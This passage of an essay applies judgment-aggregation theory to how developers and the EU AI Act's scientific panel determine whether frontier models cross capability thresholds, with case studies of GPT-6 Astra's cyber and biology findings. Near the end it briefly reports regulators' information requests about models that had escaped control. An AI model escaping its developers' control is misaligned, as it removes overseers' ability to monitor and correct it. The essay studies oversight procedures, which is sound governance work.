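|---|---|---|---|
| Every member's credence | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| Every member's answer | yes | yes | no |
| Panel | yes, 5–0 | yes, 5–0 | no, 5–0 |

A higher quota can't prevent this, because every vote is already unanimous. Supermajority rules guarantee consistency only if each member's own answers are consistent. Douven and Romeijn, in *The Discursive Dilemma as a Lottery Paradox*, state List and Pettit's impossibility theorem with the same assumption. Here every member's answers break the connecting rule, but nobody has reasoned badly, because all three answers are correct as claims about what is more likely than not. The panel would make a mistake if its record dropped "more likely than not" and stated that both conditions hold.

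More conditions widen the gap. A member with a credence of 0.7 in each of five independent conditions would accept all five but put the chance of a crossing at 17%. On the cyber threshold, a member with a credence of 0.3 in each of the two abilities would reject both but put the chance that the model has at least one at 51%.

Members can make their own answers consistent in two ways. They can derive the verdict from their rounded answers, and so vote "crossed" on a 49% chance, or they can judge the verdict directly and change their answer on one condition. This is the individual version of the choice between premise-based and conclusion-based procedures. Unless the ballot specifies which method to use, two members with identical credences may vote in opposite ways.

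### The lottery paradox

Philosophers know the one-person version of this problem as the lottery paradox, which Henry Kyburg published in 1961. *From degrees of belief to binary beliefs* (Dietrich and List, 2018) describes a lottery with a million tickets and one winner. A person has a credence of 0.999999 that any given ticket will lose. If that is high enough for belief, the person believes that each ticket will lose, while knowing that one will win. *Probabilistic Acceptance* (2013) explains that a stricter cut-off doesn't help, because a bigger lottery produces the same inconsistency.

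A capability threshold has only a few conditions, so a high credence cut-off for accepting a claim can at least prevent contradictions. Dietrich and List show that the necessary cut-offs match the supermajority quotas, so with two conditions, a claim needs a credence above two-thirds to be accepted. At this cut-off, the five specialists would accept both conditions but leave the verdict open, even though it follows from those conditions.

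The two match because vote shares behave mathematically like probabilities. Earlier, A, B and C each rejected a different one of three conditions, so each condition got two-thirds of the votes and "crossed" got none. Someone who is sure that exactly one condition fails, but has no idea which, likewise has a credence of two-thirds in each condition and zero in "crossed".

Dietrich and List use this to prove an impossibility theorem. They consider a rule that turns any coherent set of credences into complete and consistent yes-or-no beliefs, settles each question only from the credence in it, and leaves the answers unchanged if every credence is already 0 or 1. If such a rule existed, a panel could apply it to its vote shares and get a voting rule that treats members equally, because the shares don't record who voted for what. But on a closely linked agenda, such as the cyber threshold split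 into three abilities, the canonical theorem allows only dictatorships, so no such rule exists for those agendas. If a person may leave questions open but must accept everything that follows from their beliefs, the only possible cut-off for belief is a credence of 1.

Dietrich and List think the least bad response is to let a belief also depend on credences in related claims. Their version of the distance rule picks the consistent set of answers closest to the credences. For the five specialists, the set "both conditions, crossed" has a distance of 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.51 = 1.11, and the next best sets have a distance of 1.49. The rule therefore gives "crossed", although every specialist thinks a crossing slightly less likely than not. A premise-based rule can do much worse, since it can accept a verdict to which the person gives zero credence.

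The philosopher Gilbert Harman suggested accepting one claim at a time and updating the other credences after each step. A specialist who starts with extra help accepts it and still gives sufficiency a 70% chance, so she accepts that too and concludes "crossed". A specialist who starts with the verdict accepts "not crossed" at 51%. The chance of extra help then falls to 0.21/0.51, or about 41%, so she rejects it. Douven and Romeijn report the objection that the result depends on the order, as it does in sequential voting.

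They also doubt that a cleverer formula could solve the problem. In a fair lottery the tickets differ only in their numbers, so any test that uses only logic and probability must accept "this ticket will lose" for all of them or for none. Douven and Romeijn extend this argument to voting, for agendas much richer than those considered here. A solution must use the content of the claims, for instance by treating some as the definition of others. A developer's written threshold provides such a definition, but it doesn't determine how sure anyone has to be.

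### Three questions for the same panel

"Has the model crossed the threshold?", "Is it more likely than not that it has?" and "Can we rule out that it has?" sound alike, but answering yes to each requires a different level of confidence that the model has crossed. For example, specialists might answer yes to the first if they put the probability of a crossing at 95% or more, to the second if they put it above 50%, and to the third if they put it below 5%.

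| Member's credence in a crossing | Has it crossed? | More likely than not? | Can we rule it out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | no | no | yes |
| 8% | no | no | no |
| 30% | no | no | no |
| 60% | no | yes | no |
| 97% | yes | yes | no |
| Majority | no, 4–1 | no, 3–2 | no, 4–1 |

The panel's answer to all three questions is no. A developer that asked only the first could accurately report that its panel did not find a crossing, and one that asked only the third could accurately report that its panel could not rule one out. Published findings use both kinds of wording. OpenAI could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra, while Anthropic judged that its Claude Mythos 5.2 had not met a research threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*).

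One way to choose a cut-off is to compare how harmful the two errors are. If a missed crossing is four times as bad as a false alarm, a panel with credence p should treat the model as having crossed when 4p is greater than 1 − p, or when p is above 20%. A 50% cut-off suits errors that are equally bad. A 5% cut-off suits a missed crossing that is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, and a 95% cut-off suits a false alarm that is 19 times as bad as a missed crossing. A developer that chooses one of the three questions is therefore also choosing how to weigh the errors, even if it doesn't realise this.

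The answers can also differ because of missing evidence. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) gives the example of a six-sided die. Someone has seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. The evidence supports a star on one of the six sides, but a star remains possible on four. Judging by the sides seen, the probability of a star is one in three. Lohn wants experts to report how much of their uncertainty is ignorance, by dividing a total of 1 among certainty for a claim, certainty against it and ignorance.

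In this scheme, a specialist who has tested a model thoroughly might report 0.25 for a crossing, 0.75 against and 0 for ignorance. Another who has hardly tested it might report 0.001, 0.003 and 0.996. Lohn's formula, which divides the first number by the sum of the first two, gives both a probability of 25%. Neither specialist can rule out a crossing, but the second's answer is mainly a reason to run more tests, while the first's isn't likely to change with more tests of the same kind.

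### Ruling out a crossing without ruling out a condition

When every condition must hold, ruling out one condition rules out the crossing. But a panel can rule out the crossing without agreeing on which condition fails. These are three specialists' credences, again with a 5% cut-off:

| Member | Extra help | Sufficiency | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 60% | at most 2% |
| B | 60% | 2% | at most 2% |
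| C | 60% | 60% | 36% |
| Can the panel rule it out? | no, 2–1 | no, 2–1 | yes, 2–1 |

C's figure of 36% assumes that the conditions are independent. Even without that assumption, C couldn't rule out a crossing, because if two conditions each have a 60% probability, the probability that both hold is at least 20%. A and B rule out a crossing for different reasons, and no majority rules out either condition. If the panel published only its findings on the conditions, a reader might infer that the panel couldn't rule out a crossing. That inference is invalid, because two conditions can each be possible without being possible together.

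The same thing can happen when all the members agree. If they all give each of two independent conditions a 20% chance, they can't rule out either one, but they can rule out both holding, since the chance of that is 4%.

The cyber threshold reverses the problem. If every member gives each of the two abilities an independent 4% chance, the panel can rule out each one. But the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.96 × 0.96, or about 8%, so the panel can't rule out that the model is Critical. This couldn't happen to a single member under a strict notion of possibility, where ruling something out means that it happens in no situation the member considers open. It happens here because small chances add up. A panel asked whether it can rule out a crossing should therefore answer for the threshold as a whole. *Arrow-Type Impossibility for Genuinely Modal Judgments* (2026) extends the older theorems to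 claims about what is possible or necessary, so they also apply to votes on possibility.

### Abstentions and defaults

A specialist with a credence near 50% may prefer to abstain or to vote "insufficient evidence". The effect depends on how the panel counts such votes. If four of nine specialists vote "crossed", two vote "not crossed" and three vote "insufficient evidence", then "crossed" has a majority of the six yes-or-no votes but not of all nine votes.

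| Rule | Finding |
|---|---|
| The majority of yes-or-no votes decides | crossed, by 4 of 6 |
| "Crossed" needs a majority of all nine; the default is "not crossed" | not crossed, because "crossed" has 4 of 9 |
| "Not crossed" needs a majority of all nine; the default is "crossed" | crossed, because "not crossed" has 2 of 9 |

An undecided vote has the same effect as a vote against a crossing if the default is "not crossed", and as a vote for one if the default is "crossed". If the panel ignores undecided votes, each one can lower the number of votes that either side needs. Here four votes are enough instead of five, and if six members abstained, two would be enough. If a framework calls for "a majority" without specifying whether that means a majority of all members or only of those who decided, whoever counts the votes can choose how many are needed.

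*Logics for modelling collective attitudes* describes a fire alarm that sounds only if all three of its sensors detect smoke, so it stays silent if the smoke has not yet reached one of them. On a safety panel, a specialist whose tests didn't cover the dangerous ability is like that sensor. If the default is "not crossed", the panel treats the gap in the tests as evidence of safety.

In law, the burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. *More votes, more irrationality* (2019) applies the idea to the doctrinal paradox and favours voting on the outcome. OpenAI's November proposal puts a burden of proof on developers regarding their safeguards, but leaves open who has to prove that a model has, or hasn't, reached a threshold.

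A cautious default works better when applied to the verdict than to each condition. Suppose a crossing requires five independent conditions, and every panel member gives each one a 30% chance of being met. If the panel counts every condition it cannot rule out as met, it will announce a crossing, even though its members' estimates imply a probability of about 0.2%.

Members may also abstain on some questions and not others, which is sensible when they have different expertise. *Liquid Democracy* (2016) treats an abstention as a missing answer, and counts an incomplete set of answers as consistent if someone could fill the gaps without breaking the connecting rule. Every member of this panel passes that test:

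| Member | Extra help | Sufficiency | Crossed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert on information tools | yes | – | – |
| Virologist | – | yes | – |
| Generalist | – | – | no |
| Votes cast | yes, 1–0 | yes, 1–0 | no, 1–0 |

The generalist doubts that both conditions hold but doesn't know which one fails. The votes cast on each question are unanimous, but the panel's answers contradict each other. Supermajority quotas prevent this only if they require a share of all members, not just of those who vote. Under such a quota, this panel would leave every question open and have to use its default.

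### Asking for probabilities instead

Many of these problems disappear if members report their credences. The five specialists who gave 0.70, 0.70 and 0.49 contradict themselves only when those numbers are rounded to yes or no. Rounding can also make the panel's vote disagree with its average credence. If three members put the probability of a crossing at 55% and two put it at 5%, the panel votes three to two for "crossed", although the average is 35%. The opposite error occurs if three members say 45% and two say 95%, because the panel then votes three to two against "crossed" with an average of 65%.

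Numbers are also clearer than phrases. *Words of estimative probability* recounts how American intelligence analysts wrote in 1951 that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who helped run their office, took this to mean a chance of about 65%. When he asked his colleagues, their figures ranged from 20% to 80%. "Cannot rule out" is probably even vaguer, since it fits a chance of 6% as well as one of 60%.

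A panel should ask its members how likely they think the verdict is to be true, as well as how likely they think each condition is. Someone who gives two conditions 70% each can consistently give both together anything from 40% to 70%, depending on how the conditions are linked. The panel also can't safely multiply its average probabilities for the conditions. If one member gives two independent conditions 90% and 10%, and another gives them 10% and 90%, both members put the chance of a crossing at 9%, but the averages are 50% each and multiply to 25%.

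The combined credence depends on the rule used to combine the experts' credences. In Lohn's example, two experts give an outcome 15% and 20% and admit no ignorance. If their evidence is independent and the panel uses Dempster's rule, which discards the cases where the experts conflict, the combined figure is 4.2%. Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance, so the outcome remains plausible up to 32%. If both experts have read the same evidence, Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling, a form of averaging that gives about 17% with equal weights. With a 5% cut-off, the panel can rule out the outcome under Dempster's rule but not under the other two methods. Members of a safety panel mostly read the same test report, so the 17% seems closest to what they jointly know.

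The main reply to all this is that safeguards need a definite trigger. Wang and Kim (2023), in *Aggregating Credences into Beliefs*, accept that credences are better for reporting individual opinions when objective chances are available, but think a yes or no is more practical for a group conclusion that guides action, such as a jury's verdict. They also prove that collecting credences doesn't help if the panel then converts them into yes-or-no verdicts one question at a time. When the questions are closely linked, a panel that must treat its members equally and accept whatever follows from its beliefs can accept only what every member is certain of.

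That result still allows a panel to convert only one number into a yes or no. The panel can record its credences in the conditions without turning them into votes, pool the members' credences in the verdict, and compare the pooled figure with a cut-off that the developer announced in advance. With a cut-off of 20%, the five specialists at 49% would trigger the safeguards. They would report that extra help and sufficiency are each 70% likely and that a crossing is 49% likely. These figures are consistent and give outsiders more information than three votes would.

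A single member can manipulate the panel's pooled figure more easily if the panel uses the average rather than the median. Suppose five members have credences of 10%, 10%, 15%, 15% and 30%. The average is 16%, but the last member could raise it to 30% by reporting 100%. The median is 15% either way, so it is the safer choice for a single question.

With a cut-off, a small difference in credence can still decide the outcome, since a panel at 21% triggers the safeguards and one at 19% doesn't. The developer can soften this by attaching less burdensome measures, such as closer monitoring, to a lower cut-off of perhaps 5%. The panel then makes two yes-or-no findings from the same number. These are always consistent, because any credence above 20% is also above 5%.

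## Who makes the determination under frontier safety frameworks

A developer could adopt any of these procedures, but OpenAI's Preparedness Framework gives the decision to particular roles and does not mention a vote, a quorum or a majority.

### OpenAI's advisory group, chair and leadership

Under the April 2025 text, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) first reviews the test results and judges how capable the model is. Its chair "makes any final decisions needed for the SAG". The group then sends its recommendations to OpenAI Leadership, defined as the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. Leadership makes all final decisions, including whether to release the model and whether to accept any remaining risk. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review these decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course.

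The chair might look for consensus, or informally ask each member for an opinion, but the framework does not require the chair to follow the majority. OpenAI calls the basis for a finding "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence" and does not require separate answers on whether a model's help is new, whether novices can use it and whether it is sufficient. The finding is therefore one person's overall judgment, subject to that of a more senior person, and the procedure is neither premise-based nor conclusion-based.

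It is less clear whether leadership can overrule the advisory group's finding that a model has crossed a threshold, or only its recommendations for responding. One part of the framework lets the group "determine" that a threshold has been crossed and recommend safeguards. Another gives leadership "all final decisions" and lets it act without the group, which has no power to "filibuster". The most natural reading is that the group makes the finding and leadership decides on the response, but the wording also allows leadership to make its own finding.

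Whether leadership accepts a risk or overturns a finding affects how later models are handled. Suppose the group finds that a model has crossed the High threshold, and leadership wants to release it with safeguards that the group considers too weak. If leadership accepts the remaining risk, the finding stands, and the same question about safeguards will arise for the next model with the same abilities. If leadership instead declares that the model has not crossed the threshold, that decision also sets a precedent for clearing the next model.

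OpenAI's leadership appoints the chair and all the members. Members serve one-year terms, which leadership can renew, and OpenAI expects the chair's role to rotate. A member who often reaches inconvenient findings could therefore lose their seat within a year. There is no public evidence that this has happened, but the possibility gives members a reason to care about the verdict for its own sake, which is the motive that makes people misreport their views on the conditions.

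The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, wants OpenAI to end leadership's power to override the group. This is the first recommendation to the company in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). The change would make the group's findings harder to set aside, but on its own it would leave the final say with a chair whom leadership had chosen and could replace. Longer terms or appointment by the board would do more to make the group independent.

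The advisory group also has some influence over the questions. It approves the threat models behind each threshold, which describe how a capability could lead to severe harm, and it decides whether the framework covers a model when this is unclear. It can ask for more tests or for opinions from independent experts, though OpenAI doesn't require it to consult them. The group can also help redefine the thresholds it applies, because it reviews proposed changes to the framework and makes a recommendation before leadership decides.

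### A finding in stages

OpenAI splits its release decision into two questions. The advisory group assesses how capable the model is and then whether the safeguards reduce the risk enough. A release is acceptable if the model has not crossed a threshold or if the safeguards are sufficient. If the group is divided, most members may therefore find a release acceptable even though most think the model has crossed a threshold and most think the safeguards are insufficient.

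Suppose a chair consults three advisers. A thinks the model has not crossed the threshold, but that the safeguards would be too weak if it had. B thinks the model has crossed the threshold and the safeguards are strong enough. C thinks the model has crossed the threshold and the safeguards are too weak.

| Adviser | Crossed? | Safeguards sufficient? | Release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | no | no | yes |
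| B | yes | yes | yes |
| C | yes | no | no |
| Prevailing opinion | yes, 2–1 | no, 2–1 | yes, 2–1 |

A chair who adopts the prevailing opinion at each stage will recommend holding the model back, but one who only asks the advisers whether to release it will recommend release. As with any "or" rule, the conflict can't run the other way, so OpenAI's two stages can only lead to more caution than a single question about release. This assumes that the chair follows the prevailing opinion at each stage, and the framework doesn't say that the chair should.

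### What changed in 2026

In May 2026, OpenAI also published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to show how its practices fit new laws in California and the EU. Under the framework, risk assessments can draw on tests, outside research, monitoring after release and consultation with internal and external experts. This is again a list of evidence for someone to weigh. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as still "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

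OpenAI does not seem to have published the rewrite it announced in August, so its April 2025 decision rules are probably still in force.

Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, the advisory group is responsible for assessing every release that the framework covers. OpenAI describes the group's role more loosely in its November account of the safety reviews between stages of development and release. There, the company's determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group and overseen by the board committee.

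"May" could mean that the group's review has become optional, or only that some of the new reviews are too minor to need the group, since the sentence is about whether a model's combined protections are adequate at each stage, not specifically whether the model has crossed a capability threshold. The second reading seems more likely while the 2025 text stands, but OpenAI could settle this by stating which determinations must go to the group. The November account doesn't mention a vote either.

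There is also some doubt about who prepares the evidence. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models, in July 2026. OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). The dispute concerns the staff below the advisory group, not the group itself. But a chair who relies on a written report depends heavily on the people who write it, because they choose which results to include and how to describe disagreements.

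### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 gave the decision to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. Like OpenAI's arrangement, this relies on overall judgment, but two people make the judgment together. Two people who disagree have no majority, so a joint decision requires either agreement, a default, or a rule about whose opinion prevails.

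They can also agree on the verdict for different reasons, in which case they can't honestly sign the same explanation for it.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, in February 2026, was a complete rewrite that introduced Risk Reports, which estimate the combined risk from all of the company's released models. The most important later change to oversight came in April, when version 3.2 expanded the role of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body separate from management that helps choose Anthropic's board. The trust can now ask for an external review of a Risk Report, the reviewers Anthropic selects need the trust's approval, and Anthropic has to brief the trust regularly (Anthropic, 2026).

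These powers let reviewers check the reasoning, but Anthropic's description doesn't include a power to reverse a finding. They address a different weakness from the one the Future of Life Institute sees at OpenAI. A reviewer whom management cannot choose alone has less reason to please management, but management can still disagree with the reviewer. External review also works better if the report explains which conditions Anthropic thinks a model meets, because a reviewer can test a claim about one condition more easily than an overall impression.

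Anthropic announced no voting rule or new decision-maker in its summaries of versions 3.0 to 3.3 of its policy, the last of which took effect on 26 May 2026. But version 3.0 replaced the whole policy, so the 2024 rule about the chief executive and the officer may have been changed or dropped.

The summaries show how a company can deal with a disagreement about a threshold's meaning. Version 3.0 described a model that would "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the rate at which AI capabilities improve or the productivity of researchers. In version 3.1, Anthropic specified that it meant the rate of improvement.

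This settled the meaning in the policy, so officials no longer had to choose between the two readings. But the company that makes the finding also controls the definition, and in version 3.3 it revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons as well. Such changes are easiest to trust if the company makes them before it has test results for the next model.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has a separate risk acceptance step, in which the company decides whether a model's remaining risk is acceptable. This is also an overall judgment, made by the company's internal governance. It differs from a capability finding because a company can conclude that a model has crossed a threshold and still accept the risk once safeguards are in place. People who disagree about the capability might agree about the risk, or the reverse, so a record of the acceptance alone would not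 show what they thought the model could do.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to assign such roles. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four responsibilities that a developer must define and allocate: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The developer must describe the allocation in its safety framework and give the people concerned enough staff, money, information and computing power. This makes it easier to find out who is responsible for a decision, but a developer can fill all four roles without choosing a rule for combining the opinions of people who share a responsibility.

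### A public panel that votes

In the EU, the AI Act's scientific panel does vote. It has 60 independent experts, whom the European Commission appointed in June 2026 for two-year terms. The panel advises the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises developers of general-purpose models. Members must publish a declaration of interests and may not work for such a developer or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. The panel recommends candidates for chair and vice-chair by majority vote, and the Commission formally appoints them. According to the Commission, the members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair.

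The panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" about a model. The official text, on the European Commission's *Article 90* page, allows an alert if the panel has reason to suspect either of two things:

- Concrete risk: the model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at the level of the whole EU.
- Systemic-risk conditions: the model meets the conditions in Article 51 for a model with systemic risk.

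A model can also meet the Article 51 conditions in either of two ways. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), it can qualify either because it has high-impact capabilities or because the Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or impact, based on criteria such as its size and number of users. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

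The implementing rules set different quotas for different decisions. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) expresses them as shares of the membership, which give these numbers for a panel of 60:

| Decision | Share of members | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| Let the member leading a task ask for information from a developer | at least one third | 20 |
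| Issue a qualified alert | at least a simple majority | 31 |
| Adopt the panel's rules of procedure | simple majority, with the Secretariat's agreement | 31 |

A request for information needs fewer votes than an alert, which makes sense. If 31 members had to suspect a risk before the panel could ask for evidence, the panel would struggle to find risks that nobody had yet studied. The AI Office can still refuse a request that has 20 votes if it considers the request unnecessary or disproportionate.

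The vote on an alert is verdict-first. The regulation requires a majority for issuing the alert, and no separate majority for either ground. This leaves room for a real doctrinal paradox, as in this invented division of the panel:

| Number of members | Concrete risk | Systemic-risk conditions | Issue an alert? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | yes | no | yes |
| 15 | no | yes | yes |
| 25 | no | no | no |
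| Votes for yes | 20 | 15 | 35 |

The alert passes with four votes to spare, although neither ground gets close to 31 votes. The regulation also requires an alert to be "duly reasoned", but a majority of the panel rejects each possible reason. Pettit's complaint about groups that cannot defend their decisions would apply here.

Members would probably vote on a written draft, and its wording could decide the result. If members supported a draft only when they agreed with its reasoning, one that cited only the concrete risk would get 20 votes, and one that cited only the systemic-risk conditions would get 15. A draft that presented the two grounds as alternatives could get 35. Members can start preparing alerts on their own initiative, so a drafter who wants an alert to pass has good reason to include both grounds.

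Verdict-first voting still seems a reasonable choice here. When either of two grounds is enough, it misses fewer cases than voting on each ground separately. The legal standard is also low, since the European Commission's *Recital 163* requires only "reason to suspect" and describes alerts as a trigger for follow-ups such as investigations. A false alarm takes up some of the AI Office's time and may burden a developer with questions, while a missed risk may go uninvestigated. The panel can also correct or withdraw an alert.

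The requirement for a majority of all members works in the opposite direction. If only 40 members vote, 30 for and 10 against, the alert fails by one vote. The members' expertise is so varied that many could have good reasons to abstain, as an expert on medical software might when the question is about cyberattacks.

The rules of procedure could reverse this effect. The regulation requires the panel to adopt rules on voting, "including through silence procedure", in which members who don't respond by a deadline usually count as agreeing. Suppose 20 members support an alert, 10 oppose it and 30 don't reply. The alert fails in an ordinary vote, with 20 votes out of 60, but has 50 votes if silence counts as support.

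The regulation doesn't specify whether the panel may use the silence procedure for alerts. The panel needs the Secretariat's agreement to adopt its rules, and the Commission runs the Secretariat, so the panel can't settle this alone. The Commission must publish the rules, but the panel's page, last updated on 5 November 2026, doesn't appear to include them.

After the panel votes for an alert, a public authority decides what happens to the model, much as OpenAI's leadership decides after receiving its advisory group's recommendation. Within two weeks of receiving a complete alert, the AI Office has to evaluate it and decide whether to act. It can request information, evaluate the model, demand corrective measures or close the alert. An alert can also lead the Commission to classify a model as one with systemic risk, which brings extra legal duties.

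After a special meeting in October, the panel's members contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic about models that had escaped control. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, from 25 November, describes these requests and the panel's plans but mentions no qualified alert. There is therefore no public case yet to check for a conflict between the grounds and the verdict.

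### Whether the paradox matters when one person decides

One objection to applying this theory to OpenAI is that a single person makes the decision, so there are no majorities to contradict each other. A chair who accepts both conditions will also accept that the model has crossed the threshold. In terms of List and Pettit's theorem, the company has given up anonymity, and it may reasonably value an accountable official more than equal influence for every adviser.

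The objection is right about the theorem, and the chair does avoid the paradox, but the chair must still choose how to combine the specialists' advice when they disagree. With the earlier panel of five specialists, a chair who follows the majority on each condition will find 70% of crossings, while one who follows the majority of their overall recommendations will find only 48%.

Unlike a voting rule, a chair can also ask a specialist why they doubt a condition, notice that two opinions rest on the same experiment, or give a virologist's view of a pathogen more weight than a programmer's. Relying on the relevant experts for each condition can find more crossings, as it did with the earlier panel, whose members were unequally competent. This is a good argument for keeping a person in charge, but it depends on the chair knowing whose judgment to trust, which outsiders can't check if the published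 record contains only the conclusion.

One person's consistency also lasts only as long as that person stays in the job. Suppose this year's chair clears a model after finding that a certain kind of laboratory guidance is new but not sufficient to create a threat. Next year's chair clears another model after finding that the same guidance is sufficient but not new. Each chair is consistent, but the company's records now contain one finding that the guidance is new and another that it is sufficient, from which an employee could infer that both models crossed the threshold. This could happen at OpenAI, where the chair rotates.

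Written reports to leadership carry a similar risk, even under a single chair. If three advisers split as A, B and C did over the biological threshold, a chief executive who reads only the majority view on each condition will expect a finding of "crossed", while one who reads only the majority view on the verdict will expect the opposite. The chair can prevent this by sending each adviser's full answers with the recommendation and explaining which opinions the chair did not follow.

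## How published determinations were reached

No vote is on record for any of the findings described here. Only one comes with a count of individual opinions, from a survey of 16 Anthropic employees. For the rest, outsiders have the wording of the finding and the test results the company published with it.

### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical cyber threshold

OpenAI described Astra's cyber abilities in three different ways within 25 days. On 7 August, it wrote that it had concluded "last night" that it could not rule out Critical capabilities. It based this on a few days of internal tests and on "expert assessments", without naming the experts or indicating whether they agreed. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI had not yet classified the model as Critical and was still working towards a final determination. On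 18 August, OpenAI wrote that it had "determined that Astra models may have a critical level of cyber capability". The word "may" expresses the same doubt as the first statement, although "determined" sounds more like a finding. On 1 September, OpenAI wrote that it believed Astra met the threshold.

Either zero-day exploits or novel attacks would have been enough to cross the threshold, and OpenAI did not specify which condition Astra met. It explained the finding by saying that Astra can find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step". Amelia Glaese, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, told reporters the same thing, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). This explanation paraphrases the zero-day condition and doesn't mention novel attacks. OpenAI most likely thought Astra met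 the zero-day condition and left open whether it met the other.

The paraphrase is easier to satisfy than the condition. It leaves out "all severity levels" and the word "critical", and a model that needed human guidance at a few steps would satisfy the paraphrase but not the condition. The evidence in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and the September announcement covers some parts of the condition better than others.

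| Part of the zero-day condition | Published evidence |
|---|---|
| Working zero-day exploits | exploit chains against a browser and an operating system; two more zero-days used during a benchmark |
| All severity levels | several severe flaws, but no separate result for each level |
| Many hardened, real-world critical systems | one browser and one operating system in OpenAI's own tests; no fully hardened target in outside tests |
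| No human intervention | experts supervised only for safety and validation, but redirected the model once |

The redirection happened in the browser test, after Astra had spent 29 hours producing a working exploit. OpenAI's experts found that the build lacked some of the protections in the public version, so they asked Astra to adapt the exploit to the official release, which took another 12 hours. The experts gave no technical advice, but they noticed the problem and set the new goal, so people could reasonably disagree about whether that was human intervention.

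Irregular, a security company, provided the outside tests. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges in finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Its successes included zero-day attacks on browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw "no successful attacks on fully hardened targets", and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

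OpenAI did not report whether Irregular thought Astra was Critical, so this is not a published disagreement about the verdict. However, their tests support different answers about whether Astra can break into hardened systems. OpenAI did not explain the difference. Irregular may have a stricter idea of "fully hardened", or Astra may have had more resources in OpenAI's tests, where it could use up to 64 subagents (copies working on parts of the task). Specialists who had each read only one set of results could easily disagree about whether Astra meets this condition.

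Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench is weaker evidence than it looks, because that benchmark uses flaws that are already public. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given and instead used a different known flaw from memory. OpenAI's internal Sandbox Bench is closer to the condition, since 21 of its 22 flaws are zero-days. Astra exploited ten of the benchmark's targets, while GPT-5.6 Sol exploited one. But the targets resemble components of OpenAI's internal systems, and OpenAI doesn't rely on those components alone for security.

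The closest evidence on novel attacks is Irregular's test of long offensive operations in isolated environments. Astra completed nine of the ten scenarios at least once, with an average success rate of 59%. OpenAI drew no separate conclusion about the second condition from this test.

OpenAI has published no adviser's answer on either condition, and no vote or split, so an outsider can't check whether the advisers contradicted one another in the way the theory describes. OpenAI attributes the judgment that the safeguards were sufficient to its advisory group's recommendation and its leadership's determination, but attributes the capability finding only to "we".

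### Counting tests instead of people

OpenAI also rated Astra as High in biology and chemistry, and for this rating it did publish a count, of tests rather than people. It ran four tests of laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting, two areas it thinks are among the main obstacles for a novice. Because Astra refuses some dangerous questions, OpenAI also calculated each score with refusals counted as correct answers.

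| Test | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Published lab protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Unpublished lab protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

OpenAI reported that three of the four tests were above their thresholds and concluded that, as a precaution, it should treat the model as High. Without the adjustment for refusals, two tests are above their thresholds and two are below. OpenAI is also considering retiring the tacit-knowledge and unpublished-protocol tests because models may have reached the limit of what these tests can measure. Of the other two tests, one is above its threshold and one is below.

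OpenAI has not published a rule that a majority of tests decides the rating, and it also considered attacks by human experts, outside tests and earlier laboratory studies. A majority rule would be a poor one because all four tests concern the same obstacle, and none compares Astra with the tools of 2021 or measures what a novice achieves with its help. OpenAI therefore published a verdict without separate answers on extra help, novices and sufficiency.

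Outside experts had a more definite role in the finding that Astra was not Critical in biology. OpenAI used four tests of biological design, and for three of them it surveyed 14 external experts to help set the indicative thresholds. Astra fell short on all four tests. It scored 0.40 against a threshold of 0.60 when predicting how changes to a protein affect its function, and its best score was 0.45 against 0.75 when predicting whether certain coronaviruses can enter cells.

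The 14 experts were asked what score should cause concern, not whether Astra had crossed the threshold. OpenAI published the resulting figures but not the range of answers, and said the figures were difficult to set. If some experts wanted a threshold of 0.35 for the protein test and others wanted 0.85, they implicitly disagreed about Astra.

At a separate workshop, 25 scientists and biosecurity specialists helped OpenAI decide which obstacles matter and how to test for them. They also contributed to the questions rather than the verdict.

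### Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards, although it had not determined that the model needed them. Its policy at the time grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). A model needed ASL-3 safeguards if it could "significantly assist" people with basic scientific training "in obtaining, producing, or deploying" chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

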